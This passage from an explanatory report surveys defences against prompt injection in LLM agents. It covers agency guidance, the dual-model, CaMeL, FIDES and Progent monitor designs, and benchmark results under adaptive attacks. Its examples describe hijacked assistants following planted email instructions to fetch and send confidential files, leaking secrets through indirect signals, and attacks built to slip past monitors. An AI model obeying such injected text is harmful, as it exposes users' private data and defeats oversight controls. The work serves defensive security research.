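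The government agencies have no product to sell, but they rely heavily on judgement too. David C cites two research papers on secure system design and Microsoft's work on marking untrusted text. ANSSI mostly cites official guidance, along with some research on indirect prompt injection and on vulnerabilities in AI-written code. BSI compiled its guide from public sources, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). The agencies agree with NCC Group on limiting access, which is some reassurance that the advice is more than a sales pitch, but it isn't independent experimental confirmation.

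For its 2026 list, OWASP analysed real incidents for the first time, 7,714 of them according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The ranking is still based on a vote among practitioners, and the results sometimes differed from the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first despite relatively few recorded incidents. The voters may have overestimated the risk, or many attacks may go unnoticed, as the theft of the salary file might. OWASP's sponsors include security companies, which is another reason to treat the ranking as informed opinion.

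### Choosing controls by score or by reach

The score helps a firm meet NIST's requirement that a compensating control give protection comparable to the missing one, because the firm can't tell what is comparable without knowing how far its model falls short. Scores also help a firm decide which models to replace or protect first, and they can show that an update has made a model easier to manipulate even though its tools haven't changed. For harm through text, the score may be the most useful measure available. A chatbot without tools can reach only its users, so such models differ mainly in how often they give harmful answers.

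A model's score depends on the attacker, so a fixed threshold would require an agreed test. A model could pass that test and still fail against an attack written the following week. A published score can also become out of date if the deployer trains the model further.

A firm can more easily establish what a system can reach. It can list the files, tools and network addresses available to the model, and an attacker can't add to the list by rewording an email, provided the controls work. This is the basis of NCC Group's advice to change a model's capabilities according to the data it is reading. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* likewise starts by identifying what most needs protection.

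The amount of damage a system can do can matter more than how often attacks on its model succeed. Suppose an attack on a weak model succeeds half the time, but the system can do at most £1,000 of damage. The expected loss is at most £500 per attack. A stronger model that fails 1% of the time, in a system that could lose £1 million, has an expected loss of up to £10,000 per attack. Rules based on the score alone would put the stricter controls on the first system.

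A model's robustness still matters after a firm has removed all the access it can spare, because it determines how often someone abuses the access that remains. Robustness also affects how much work and risk human approval involves, since an easily hijacked model will send reviewers more bad requests, and a tired reviewer could approve any of them.

It is better to choose the type of control based on what the model can access, and to use the score to decide how much filtering and review to add or whether to replace the model. Even the most robust models sometimes fail, so access limits are needed whatever the score, and they should be tighter for models that score poorly.

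### Three uses of one weak model

Suppose a firm uses the same easily manipulated model for a public chatbot, a code interpreter and an office assistant. The model's robustness score is the same in all three cases, but the recommended safeguards differ greatly.

A public chatbot answers questions on the firm's website and has no tools or access to internal data. An attacker can get it to produce abuse or dangerous instructions under the firm's name, but can't use it to steal files. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* also covers unintended harm, such as an incorrect recommendation that makes the firm liable.

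Filtering is the most important safeguard for models that score poorly. For public services, ANSSI recommends authenticating users, analysing every query and checking each response before the user sees it. Requiring customers to log in will put some of them off, but it lets the firm limit repeated attempts by one person. The filter should examine the whole conversation as well as single messages.

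A filter for harmful content can miss an inaccurate answer. Burt and colleagues give the example of plausible but inaccurate financial guidance, which contains no forbidden words. For questions where such an error would be serious, the firm could use approved answers or pass the customer to an employee. ANSSI recommends always having a way to provide the service without AI, in case the system fails.

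If the chatbot is later able to look up orders, it will also need access controls. NCC Group recommends that the surrounding software attach the logged-in customer's credentials to each request. The model then can't retrieve another customer's order, even if someone gets it to request one.

Employees might upload spreadsheets to a code interpreter, where the model writes and runs code to analyse them. A malicious instruction in a spreadsheet could make the model write code that attacks the machine. NVIDIA calls running model-written code without enough isolation one of the most serious and recurring flaws it finds. It warns that an attacker can get a malicious command past guardrails by hiding it under layers of obfuscation.

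NVIDIA's preferred solution is to avoid running generated code. If employees only need charts, the model can choose from a fixed menu, such as a bar chart of sales by month, and ordinary software can draw it. An attacker who controls the model could still produce a misleading chart but couldn't run their own code. If the work requires new code, NVIDIA recommends running it in an isolated sandbox.

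ANSSI recommends prohibiting the automatic execution of AI-generated code in the firm's software development environment, so the interpreter should run elsewhere. It also recommends keeping an AI system in its own zone, to prevent an attacker who takes it over from moving to other systems. Both recommendations apply largely regardless of the model's refusal rate. A sandbox doesn't make the analysis correct, so someone still has to check any results the firm intends to rely on.

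The office assistant is the hardest case because it reads email from strangers, can open confidential files and can send messages. David C's rule would limit it to a stranger's privileges while it reads a stranger's email. NCC Group is just as strict, and would disable all the model's other capabilities whenever it has to work on untrusted data.

The firm could apply this by splitting the morning's work. When the employee asks for a summary of the overnight email, the assistant can read the messages but can't open the shared drive or send anything. The planted instruction may still fool the model into trying to open the salary file, but the attempt fails because the tool isn't available. The software logs the failed call, and the security team can investigate the email.

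NCC Group warns that a model's output is only as trustworthy as its input, so a malicious email might get the model to copy an instruction into its summary. If that summary is still in the conversation when the assistant regains access to the files, the assistant might follow the instruction. The later task therefore needs a new conversation without the email or the summary.

When the employee wants to send a reply, the software should display the recipient, text and attachments, and wait for the employee to press a button that the model can't operate. NCC Group recommends this kind of confirmation for most actions that change something. NVIDIA also suggests keeping external email out of the assistant's searches, or making it a separate source, and letting employees choose whether a search includes files from outside the organisation. To prevent leaks through links and images, the program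 that displays the assistant's answers should load images only from approved sites and show the full address of any link before opening it.

These restrictions make the assistant less convenient, because it can no longer read a supplier's email, find the relevant contract and send an answer without involving the employee. If the firm's plans depend on the assistant doing this with confidential files, the guidance suggests refusing that use, even for a model with a better robustness score.

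## How separating decisions from untrusted text limits an attack

If a deployer can't trust the model to refuse a stranger's instructions, something outside the model has to decide which of its proposed actions take effect. A crude way to do this is to take away an assistant's sending tool while it reads email.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same channel as voices, so callers could forge the tones. The industry eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this approach, but the principles behind it are decades older than the company.

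### Reference monitors, least privilege and the Biba rule

The idea of a reference monitor comes from a study that J. P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. Anderson required the monitor to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify.

An office assistant could easily fail all three requirements. If the mail tool goes through the monitor but the program that displays answers can fetch images from anywhere, those image requests escape the check. If the assistant can edit the file that holds the policy, a stranger's email could lead it to change the rules. And if the monitor is itself a language model, nobody can verify how it will respond to every input.

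Least privilege, one of the principles Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because the access an agent needs changes with each request. Shi, He and colleagues point out in *Progent* (2025) that an agent needs to send email when the task is to give Alice an update, but not when the task is to summarise unread messages. A permanent list of permissions that covers both tasks is too broad for the second. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended safe defaults, so a monitor should refuse anything that no rule allows.

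The third idea, which Kenneth Biba published in 1977, concerns integrity, or how far one can trust data or a process. Under Biba's rules, a process that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, and a process may not alter anything above its own level. An agent's model that has read a stranger's email therefore may not authorise an action that requires the employee's authority. Only someone with that authority, such as the employee, can do so.

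### One rule for the office assistant

The firm could write Biba's idea as a plain policy rule:

> The assistant may send an email only if no text from outside the firm has influenced the decision to send it or the choice of recipient.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to have the monitor keep one label for the whole conversation. The label starts as trusted when the employee asks for a summary of the overnight email. The monitor allows the model to fetch the messages, which brings the stranger's text into the conversation and changes the label to untrusted. The model then follows the planted instruction and tries to open the salary file, and the monitor allows this because the rule covers only sending. When the model tries to send the file to the stranger, the monitor blocks it because the label is untrusted. The monitor returns an error, and the model then writes the summary.

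The monitor didn't have to recognise the email as an attack, but it would also have blocked a harmless note to the employee's manager, because it can't determine which part of the conversation led the model to send something. After one outside message, the assistant can't send anything for the rest of the conversation.

The timing of the restriction also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares three points at which software might withdraw the sending tool. If the agent loses the tool after reading an untrusted email and then a secret, it can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If it loses the tool after the email but before the secret, it can still send anything private that was in its memory from the start. Only withdrawing the tool before the untrusted email arrives prevents both leaks.

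The designs below try to keep this protection while letting the assistant do more.

### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the employee's request and can use tools, but never sees the email. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

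For the morning summary, the privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch the email. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as VAR2, and again returns only the name. The privileged model then sends a request to show VAR2 to the employee. The quarantined model is the only model that has received the stranger's instruction, and it can't open files or send messages.

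The controller may pass an answer to the privileged model if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because it is one category from a fixed list. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to send one document to one address, but the quarantined model has to find that address in the notes. Someone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction that makes it return a different address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the two-model split protects control flow (the choice and order of actions) but not necessarily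 data flow (the values those actions use).

### CaMeL's planned program

DeepMind's own design, CaMeL, adds protection for data flow. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
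address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = read_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. If the notes are untrusted, the address taken from them is too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

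Under the office rule, the interpreter would stop the last line because untrusted text determined the recipient. The software could then ask the employee to confirm the address, or skip the question if the address is on a list the employee already trusts. The program for the morning summary has no line that sends email, and the stranger can't add one.

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a CaMeL policy examines one call at a time, so it can't naturally express a requirement such as "close every ticket you open". A plan that lacks a necessary approval also fails only at the forbidden step, after the earlier steps have run. Their extension checks the whole program against such requirements before the program runs. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

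### FIDES's labels

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the model choose each action as it goes and tracks labels on data throughout the run. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give data an integrity label, for whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a text derived from both.

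Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies. The integrity policy permits a consequential tool call only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy permits the agent to send information only to people who may read it. Either policy would keep the salary file from the stranger. With only the confidentiality policy, though, the stranger could still make the assistant send the file to a colleague who is entitled to see it, and an employee could deliberately send it outside the firm if only the integrity policy were in place.

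FIDES hides an untrusted value in a variable, much as Willison's controller does, but only if the value would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The model sees the rest of the tool's result. If the employee wants to send a manager a summary of the email, the model can have a quarantined model write the summary, then pass on the variable that holds it without reading it. The decision to send and the recipient are still trusted, so the office rule allows the message even though its text comes from outsiders. The stricter integrity policy, which also requires trusted arguments, would block the message.

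### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted.

For the morning summary, the list might allow the agent to read the overnight email and nothing else. When the stranger's text leads the agent to request the salary file, no rule matches, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error that reminds the agent of its original task. This stops the theft one step earlier than the office rule did.

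Some tasks need more access once they are under way. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in Alice's email. The list turns out to involve reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. A model therefore proposes new rules as information arrives, but it reads untrusted text, so an attack could manipulate it too.

To limit that risk, Progent compares the old and new lists with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new list allows only calls that the old one already allowed, it takes effect at once. For example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name, the rules can narrow from posting to anyone to posting only to that user. If the new list would allow any additional call, it needs approval. A later email that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox can therefore, at worst,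 trigger a request for approval.

Progent can work with existing agents, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require a new planner. But as Narisetty and colleagues note, Progent doesn't track where an argument came from. If an assistant has to email many new suppliers, a rule that allows any address would also allow the stranger's. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, but the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent, which violates Anderson's first requirement. Developers can have those calls checked by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

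### What each design guarantees

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | Outside text never reaches the model that chooses actions, except as answers the controller has verified | The user's request is safe, and the controller makes no mistakes |
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add steps to the program, and every tool call has to pass its policy | The planner sees only trusted text, and the tags and policies are correct |
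| FIDES | Untrusted text can't authorise a consequential call, and secrets don't flow directly to people who may not read them | The labels and policies are correct, and the user's request and the tool descriptions are safe |
| Progent | The set of permitted tool calls can't grow without approval | The first list suits the task, the approver refuses bad requests, and every call passes through the check |

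These guarantees don't rule out every attack. For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy. This property requires that if the same sequence of tool calls runs on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, the results look the same to an outsider. The calls therefore can't copy a secret into a public place, but a secret may still influence which calls the agent makes.

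A stronger property, noninterference, would make everything an outsider sees independent of the secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) credits FIDES with noninterference, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy for it.

For Progent, let A(P) be the set of calls that a list P permits. Until someone approves an expansion, successive lists satisfy

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

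The guarantee doesn't ensure that P₀ is a good list, and it offers no protection if the software approves every expansion automatically, as Shi and colleagues had it do in their main tests to simulate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), apparently discussing an earlier version of Progent, warns that malicious tool results could loosen the rules during an update. The solver prevents this from happening without approval, but the approver still has to refuse.

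CaMeL has no comparable proof that its tracking is sound, according to Garby and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proves some security properties for a version with several agents. In that version, untrusted data can still determine which planned branch the program follows. An attacker couldn't add a payment to the plan, but could perhaps trigger one the plan already allowed under some condition.

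Dongol gives a computer-checked security proof for the simple approach of removing tools. It compares a real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection doesn't let an outsider distinguish between any secrets that they couldn't also tell apart using the imaginary agent. Dongol proves that this holds if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call.

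The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model obeys it, and that the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not when each step happens. The proof covers only leaks, so it wouldn't rule out an attack that deletes a shared drive. It also requires a plan fixed in advance, whereas the office assistant in the trace chose each call as it went.

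### Text that misleads the reader

All four designs control actions, so none of them prevents a false sentence. A malicious email could make the morning summary leave out an urgent complaint, and the employee would have no reason to suspect it. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes a quarantined model produce an empty summary. When the assistant sends a summary to someone, they suggest a stricter policy under which the text must also be trusted. But this would prevent the assistant from sending any summary of outside email.

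Untrusted text can also persuade a person to do what the assistant can't. Willison imagines a message that tells the user to copy a block of scrambled private data into a website. The proposed remedy is another model that warns about such requests. That model can make mistakes, and a very cautious one will interrupt people unnecessarily, though Willison considers that acceptable for a warning.

An attacker can also stay within the permitted actions. If the employee asks the assistant to choose and order a printer, an attacker might use a product page to manipulate the assistant into picking their printer. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope because the user authorised buying a printer. A firm could restrict purchases to approved products, but then the assistant would have less to choose from.

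Jailbreaks also fall outside these designs, which treat the user's request as trusted, so the firm still needs an output filter.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted content

Keeping outside text away from decisions works best when the user's request already determines what to do. If an employee asks the assistant to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the email has to influence the action. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers and argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that existing benchmarks mostly leave out such tasks. Defences that ignore outside text can therefore look more useful in tests than they would be at work.

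One remedy is to let very little information reach the planner. In FIDES, the planner can ask a quarantined model whether an email proposes a meeting and accept only a yes or no. It then has a quarantined model extract the date and participants, and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. A yes or no can't carry a planted instruction, but it can still be wrong. The sender can also choose a false date, and the policy has to permit a calendar entry with untrusted details. This method works only for actions that someone has foreseen, so it can't handle a request to do whatever Alice's email says.

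Another remedy is to ask the employee for approval, which Dongol's examples show should cover the exact message. Suppose the employee approves a reply, but the software records only that the assistant may send one email. A hijacked model can use that permission to send private data instead. If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the monitor blocks that email. However, this creates more work for the employee, who may start approving requests without reading them.

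Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind a system can make secure.

### Who assigns the labels

A monitor that relies on labels can only be as accurate as the labels. If a colleague forwards the stranger's email, the sender is inside the firm but an outsider wrote the text. An employee might also paste part of a web page into a request, and the software would then treat the pasted text as the employee's own words. Dongol notes that even a calendar can be a bad source of trusted data if outsiders can add invitations to it.

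Confidentiality labels have similar problems. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who is allowed to read it, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

The safer choice is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and confidential. This blocks more legitimate work, at least until someone labels the firm's files and tools properly. Costa and colleagues mention a more convenient option, in which the software marks a document as trusted if a classifier finds no planted instructions in it. But the software would then trust any malicious document that fooled the classifier, so they caution against relying too much on such checks.

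Progent doesn't need labels on data, but someone still has to decide what each task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone. Having a model write them saves work but introduces the model's own mistakes.

### Indirect signals

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it. If it sends a routine message only when a confidential figure is high, anyone who sees the message learns something about the figure. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of leak, and timing can leak information in a similar way.

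Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tags can miss some of these signals. If a secret determines whether a step runs and the step is skipped, the value it would have changed can keep its public tag. When a policy blocks an action, the block can also reveal a little, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

Garby and colleagues propose a programming language for agents that tracks these influences as well, with a computer-checked proof of a form of noninterference. Their guarantee still allows a small leak, since whether a program finishes can reveal some information. The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference would amount to banning an agent from using tools with public effects after it has read anything secret. Dongol gives the example of an assistant whose job is to tell people when its owner is free, which noninterference would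 forbid.

Dongol's comparison with an agent that ignores injections allows such intended disclosures, but it can allow too much. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell an outsider whether one guess at a secret number is right, and an injection makes it reveal the number itself. This still counts as secure under the basic definition, because for any two possible numbers, some guess would tell them apart. A firm that has to limit how much an outsider learns at once would need a stricter test.

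### Whether the guarantee depends on the model

If the rules forbid an action and the monitor works, the action is blocked no matter how easily an attack fools the model. Under the office rule, neither a weak model nor a strong one can send the salary file to the stranger. But if the attacker only wants to plant a false statement in the summary, the weak model will still comply more often.

Robustness also matters if a model helps make the security decision. In Progent, planted text can't affect the first list of rules, but a poor model might make that list too broad. A model that is easily misled by injections will also propose more bad expansions of the list, which gives the approver more chances to make a mistake.

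As Dongol points out, a monitor that denied every call would pass the security test, because the imaginary agent would be just as restricted. A firm therefore has to test separately whether the assistant can still do the employee's task.

Task success depends largely on the model's capability. A CaMeL planner has to write a correct program, and a FIDES planner has to work with values hidden from it. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that brought in untrusted data. OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o1 completed more tasks under the same policies. Robustness can also affect task success. In one of Dongol's examples, a hijacked model uses up the employee's approval on a message of its own, so the monitor blocks the real reply.

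A model can be capable and still have weak guardrails, as FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. Such a model could reasonably do the planning in CaMeL, where it wouldn't read the stranger's email. A smaller model could do the quarantined reading, which is easier, and could run on the firm's own computers to keep the email private. With a small, unskilled model as the planner, the stranger still couldn't add steps to the program, but the assistant would probably finish fewer tasks.

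## Experiments on controls over an agent's actions

Most experiments on these designs use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that runs an agent in a simulated workplace and plants instructions in what the agent reads. *PI-Hunter* (2026) lists four settings: a bank account, the chat service Slack, an office suite with email, calendar and files, and a travel service. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. The attacker hides an instruction in the same file to do something else, such as send a payment to another account.

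AgentDojo combines each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which produces 629 attack cases from 97 user tasks. Researchers score attack success over these cases and measure utility with and without an attack.

### The designers' own results

Narisetty and colleagues collected the designers' published figures. Progent lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. An agent running OpenAI's o3 inside CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% undefended. No attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

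Seven points of utility is a small loss for that much protection. But the designers chose the models, and most of their evidence comes from attacks that existed before the designs did. Many filters also performed well against fixed attacks until researchers adapted the attacks to them.

### Separating the reader from the sender

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a simpler design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They split an email assistant into a reader, which sees the email but can't send anything, and an actor, which can send but sees only the reader's summary. Separately, they made the assistant write its summary in fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items, to strip out an attacker's persuasive framing.

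Cheng and Tsao compared the defences using attacks from a public Microsoft competition. Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the competition, they used only the 649 (2.83%) that also beat an undefended OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini.

| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
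| Both | 0 | 0% |

The 100% in the first row results from how the attacks were selected. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks probably succeeded by luck and would have failed a second time even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao report no second undefended run, so their comparison attributes those failures to the defences too. This effect can be large. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) took 11 attacks that had beaten their own defended agent and ran each five more times, and none worked again.

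The selection also left out 22,250 attacks that had failed against the undefended agent. Some of them might work on an agent with different prompts and an extra step. Cheng and Tsao estimate that isolation alone would let through 0.009% of the full set, but the estimate holds only if none of the omitted attacks would succeed.

The comparison between the defences is more reliable, because each faced the same attacks. The difference between 92 successes and 2 is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 2 and 0 could easily be. Even with no successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate could be nearly 0.5%.

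The isolation is also less strict than in Willison's two-model design, because the actor reads text the reader wrote. With both measures on, 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected content. The actor didn't act on it, but a weaker one might. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, did not test attacks designed to still work after summarization, and did not report how many legitimate tasks the assistant still completed.

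### Progent on a small open-weight model

Narisetty and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles a firm hosting its own weak model. They applied Progent to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model running on a single graphics processor. The same model also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's designers had used the stronger GPT-4o for this. The researchers tested the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's settings and ran the full test three times.

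The researchers first tested AgentDojo's standard attack with and without Progent. They then wrote an adaptive attack on the model that writes Progent's rules, which is the only part of Progent that is a model. The planted text presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the model would add a rule permitting it.

| Setting | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, undefended | Utility, Progent |
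|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

(The utility figures are for runs under the standard attack.)

No attack worked in the office suite, even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues checked whether the test was broken and found that the planted text did reach the model. In one case, the user asked for a summary of a day's appointments, and a calendar entry told the agent to email a security code to a stranger. The model read the entry but only answered the user's question. It could carry out three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so inability can't explain all the failures.

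The researchers think this happened because the user's tasks in this setting were mostly to read and summarise, and the small model only gave answers. In banking and Slack, the agent was already sending money or posting messages, so it readily took one more such action.

The office assistant's morning summary is this kind of read-only task, but the result offers a firm little reassurance because it rests on eight tasks, one model and one fixed attack. When Hu and colleagues ran the standard attack on all of AgentDojo's office tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 23.6% of the time.

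The zeros also lower the averages. In banking and Slack alone, Progent still reduced mean attack success roughly sixfold, from about 39% to about 6%.

However, Progent halved the agent's utility in the office suite, where there were no successful attacks to prevent. Runs with Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as runs without it, because Progent used a model to write the first rules and again at each tool call. For a firm with its own hardware, this would mostly mean longer waits and less spare capacity.

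The adaptive attack's low success rate is hard to interpret. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the malicious action as routine also made the instruction less forceful and the agent less likely to follow it. Testing the attack on the undefended agent would have shown whether Progent was strong or the attack was weak, but they didn't do this. In banking, the adaptive attack did only slightly better than the standard one, with about 8 successes in 216 attempts compared with 4.

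Progent's designers had found similar rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, in their own adaptive tests with GPT-4o. The agreement is reassuring, but neither result rules out a stronger attack. Narisetty and colleagues mention two attacks they haven't run, one optimised with access to the model's weights and one that reaches its goal using only actions the rules permit.

They also left out the travel setting because the small model kept getting stuck in very long loops, which suggests that utility there would have been poor. Their employer, LaunchSafe, has an interest in showing that this approach works, but they call the result one small data point and publish costs that would put off many buyers.

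### Attacks that adjust to the defence

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader adaptive test in *AutoDojo*, covering ten defences on five models in every AgentDojo setting except the office suite. The attacker is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that writes a text to plant, is told how often it worked, and tries again for six rounds. It isn't told which defence it faces and has to infer this from the results. The table gives the results for Progent and CaMeL, with utility measured without attacks.

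| Model | Attack success: undefended | Progent | CaMeL | Utility: undefended | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

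Adapting the attack made little difference to either design. On GPT-4o mini, the standard attack succeeded against Progent 8.2% of the time, slightly more often than the adaptive attack. A detector that had blocked every standard attack on that model failed 28.0% of the time against attacks adapted by the same procedure. This is the best evidence so far that a monitor over actions is harder to defeat than a filter over text.

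CaMeL kept the attack success rate below 2% on every model, regardless of how easily the model was hijacked without it. Progent's remaining failures were most common on GPT-4o mini, the easiest model to hijack, so a model's own resistance to attack still matters under looser rules.

Ma and colleagues may have underestimated how well an attacker could do against Progent, because they saved money by developing the attacks against a version with a cheaper rule-writing model, then measured success against one that used GPT-4o. Progent was also weaker on user tasks that leave the choice of action entirely to outside text, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list from a website. On those tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the adaptive attack raised the number of successes against Progent from 1 in 24 cases to 5. The numbers are small, but one would expect a monitor to struggle on such tasks.

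Hu and colleagues gave their attacker more knowledge. In their Twin Agent design, one agent reads untrusted text and may pass a hint of 100 or 200 characters to a second agent, which can act. A detector checks each hint. Against standard attacks on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the design cut attack success from 41.5% to 0.1%. Average utility rose from 61.9% to 62.9%, although utility in Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

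For the adaptive attack, the researchers switched to GPT-5.2 and a set of software-repair tasks with malicious text in the bug reports. They optimised malicious hints in advance, then planted instructions to make the reading agent copy those hints word for word. The reading agent could always be made to do this. A malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and in 11 of those 57 (4.7% of all tasks) the acting agent did the damage. At this hint length, the defended agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary one.

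Twin Agent's security depends on the acting agent being hard to hijack with a short text. Hu and colleagues assume this because the strongest current models seem to need long attacks, but they offer no formal guarantee. They found that longer hints improved utility and also made attacks more likely to succeed. Short texts may be enough to hijack a weak model, so a deployer who used one as the acting agent would have little reason to expect the same security.

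### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo's tasks are short, and an agent can usually plan every step before it reads anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of the 97 tasks that require a change of plan, so a defence that holds an agent to its first plan loses little performance on this benchmark.

Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, averaging 7.1 steps compared with AgentDojo's 3.5. Every task requires replanning and includes a harmless third-party instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The table shows how many tasks agents completed without an attack.

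| Model | Undefended | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0% |

CaMeL failed because it writes its whole program before it has the information the program needs. Progent can revise its rules, but Li and colleagues found that it misjudged which of the many tools a task required, and these mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. Attack success was also very low, at most 1.7% for Progent and zero for CaMeL, but an attacker has few opportunities against an agent that completes no tasks.

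The test is somewhat unfair to both designs. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without asking. But user approval is one of the main ways these designs are meant to handle actions that depend on outside text. CaMeL also needs policies written for each setting, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn runs. A firm with carefully written policies and an employee willing to answer confirmation requests would do better than zero, though nobody has measured by how much.

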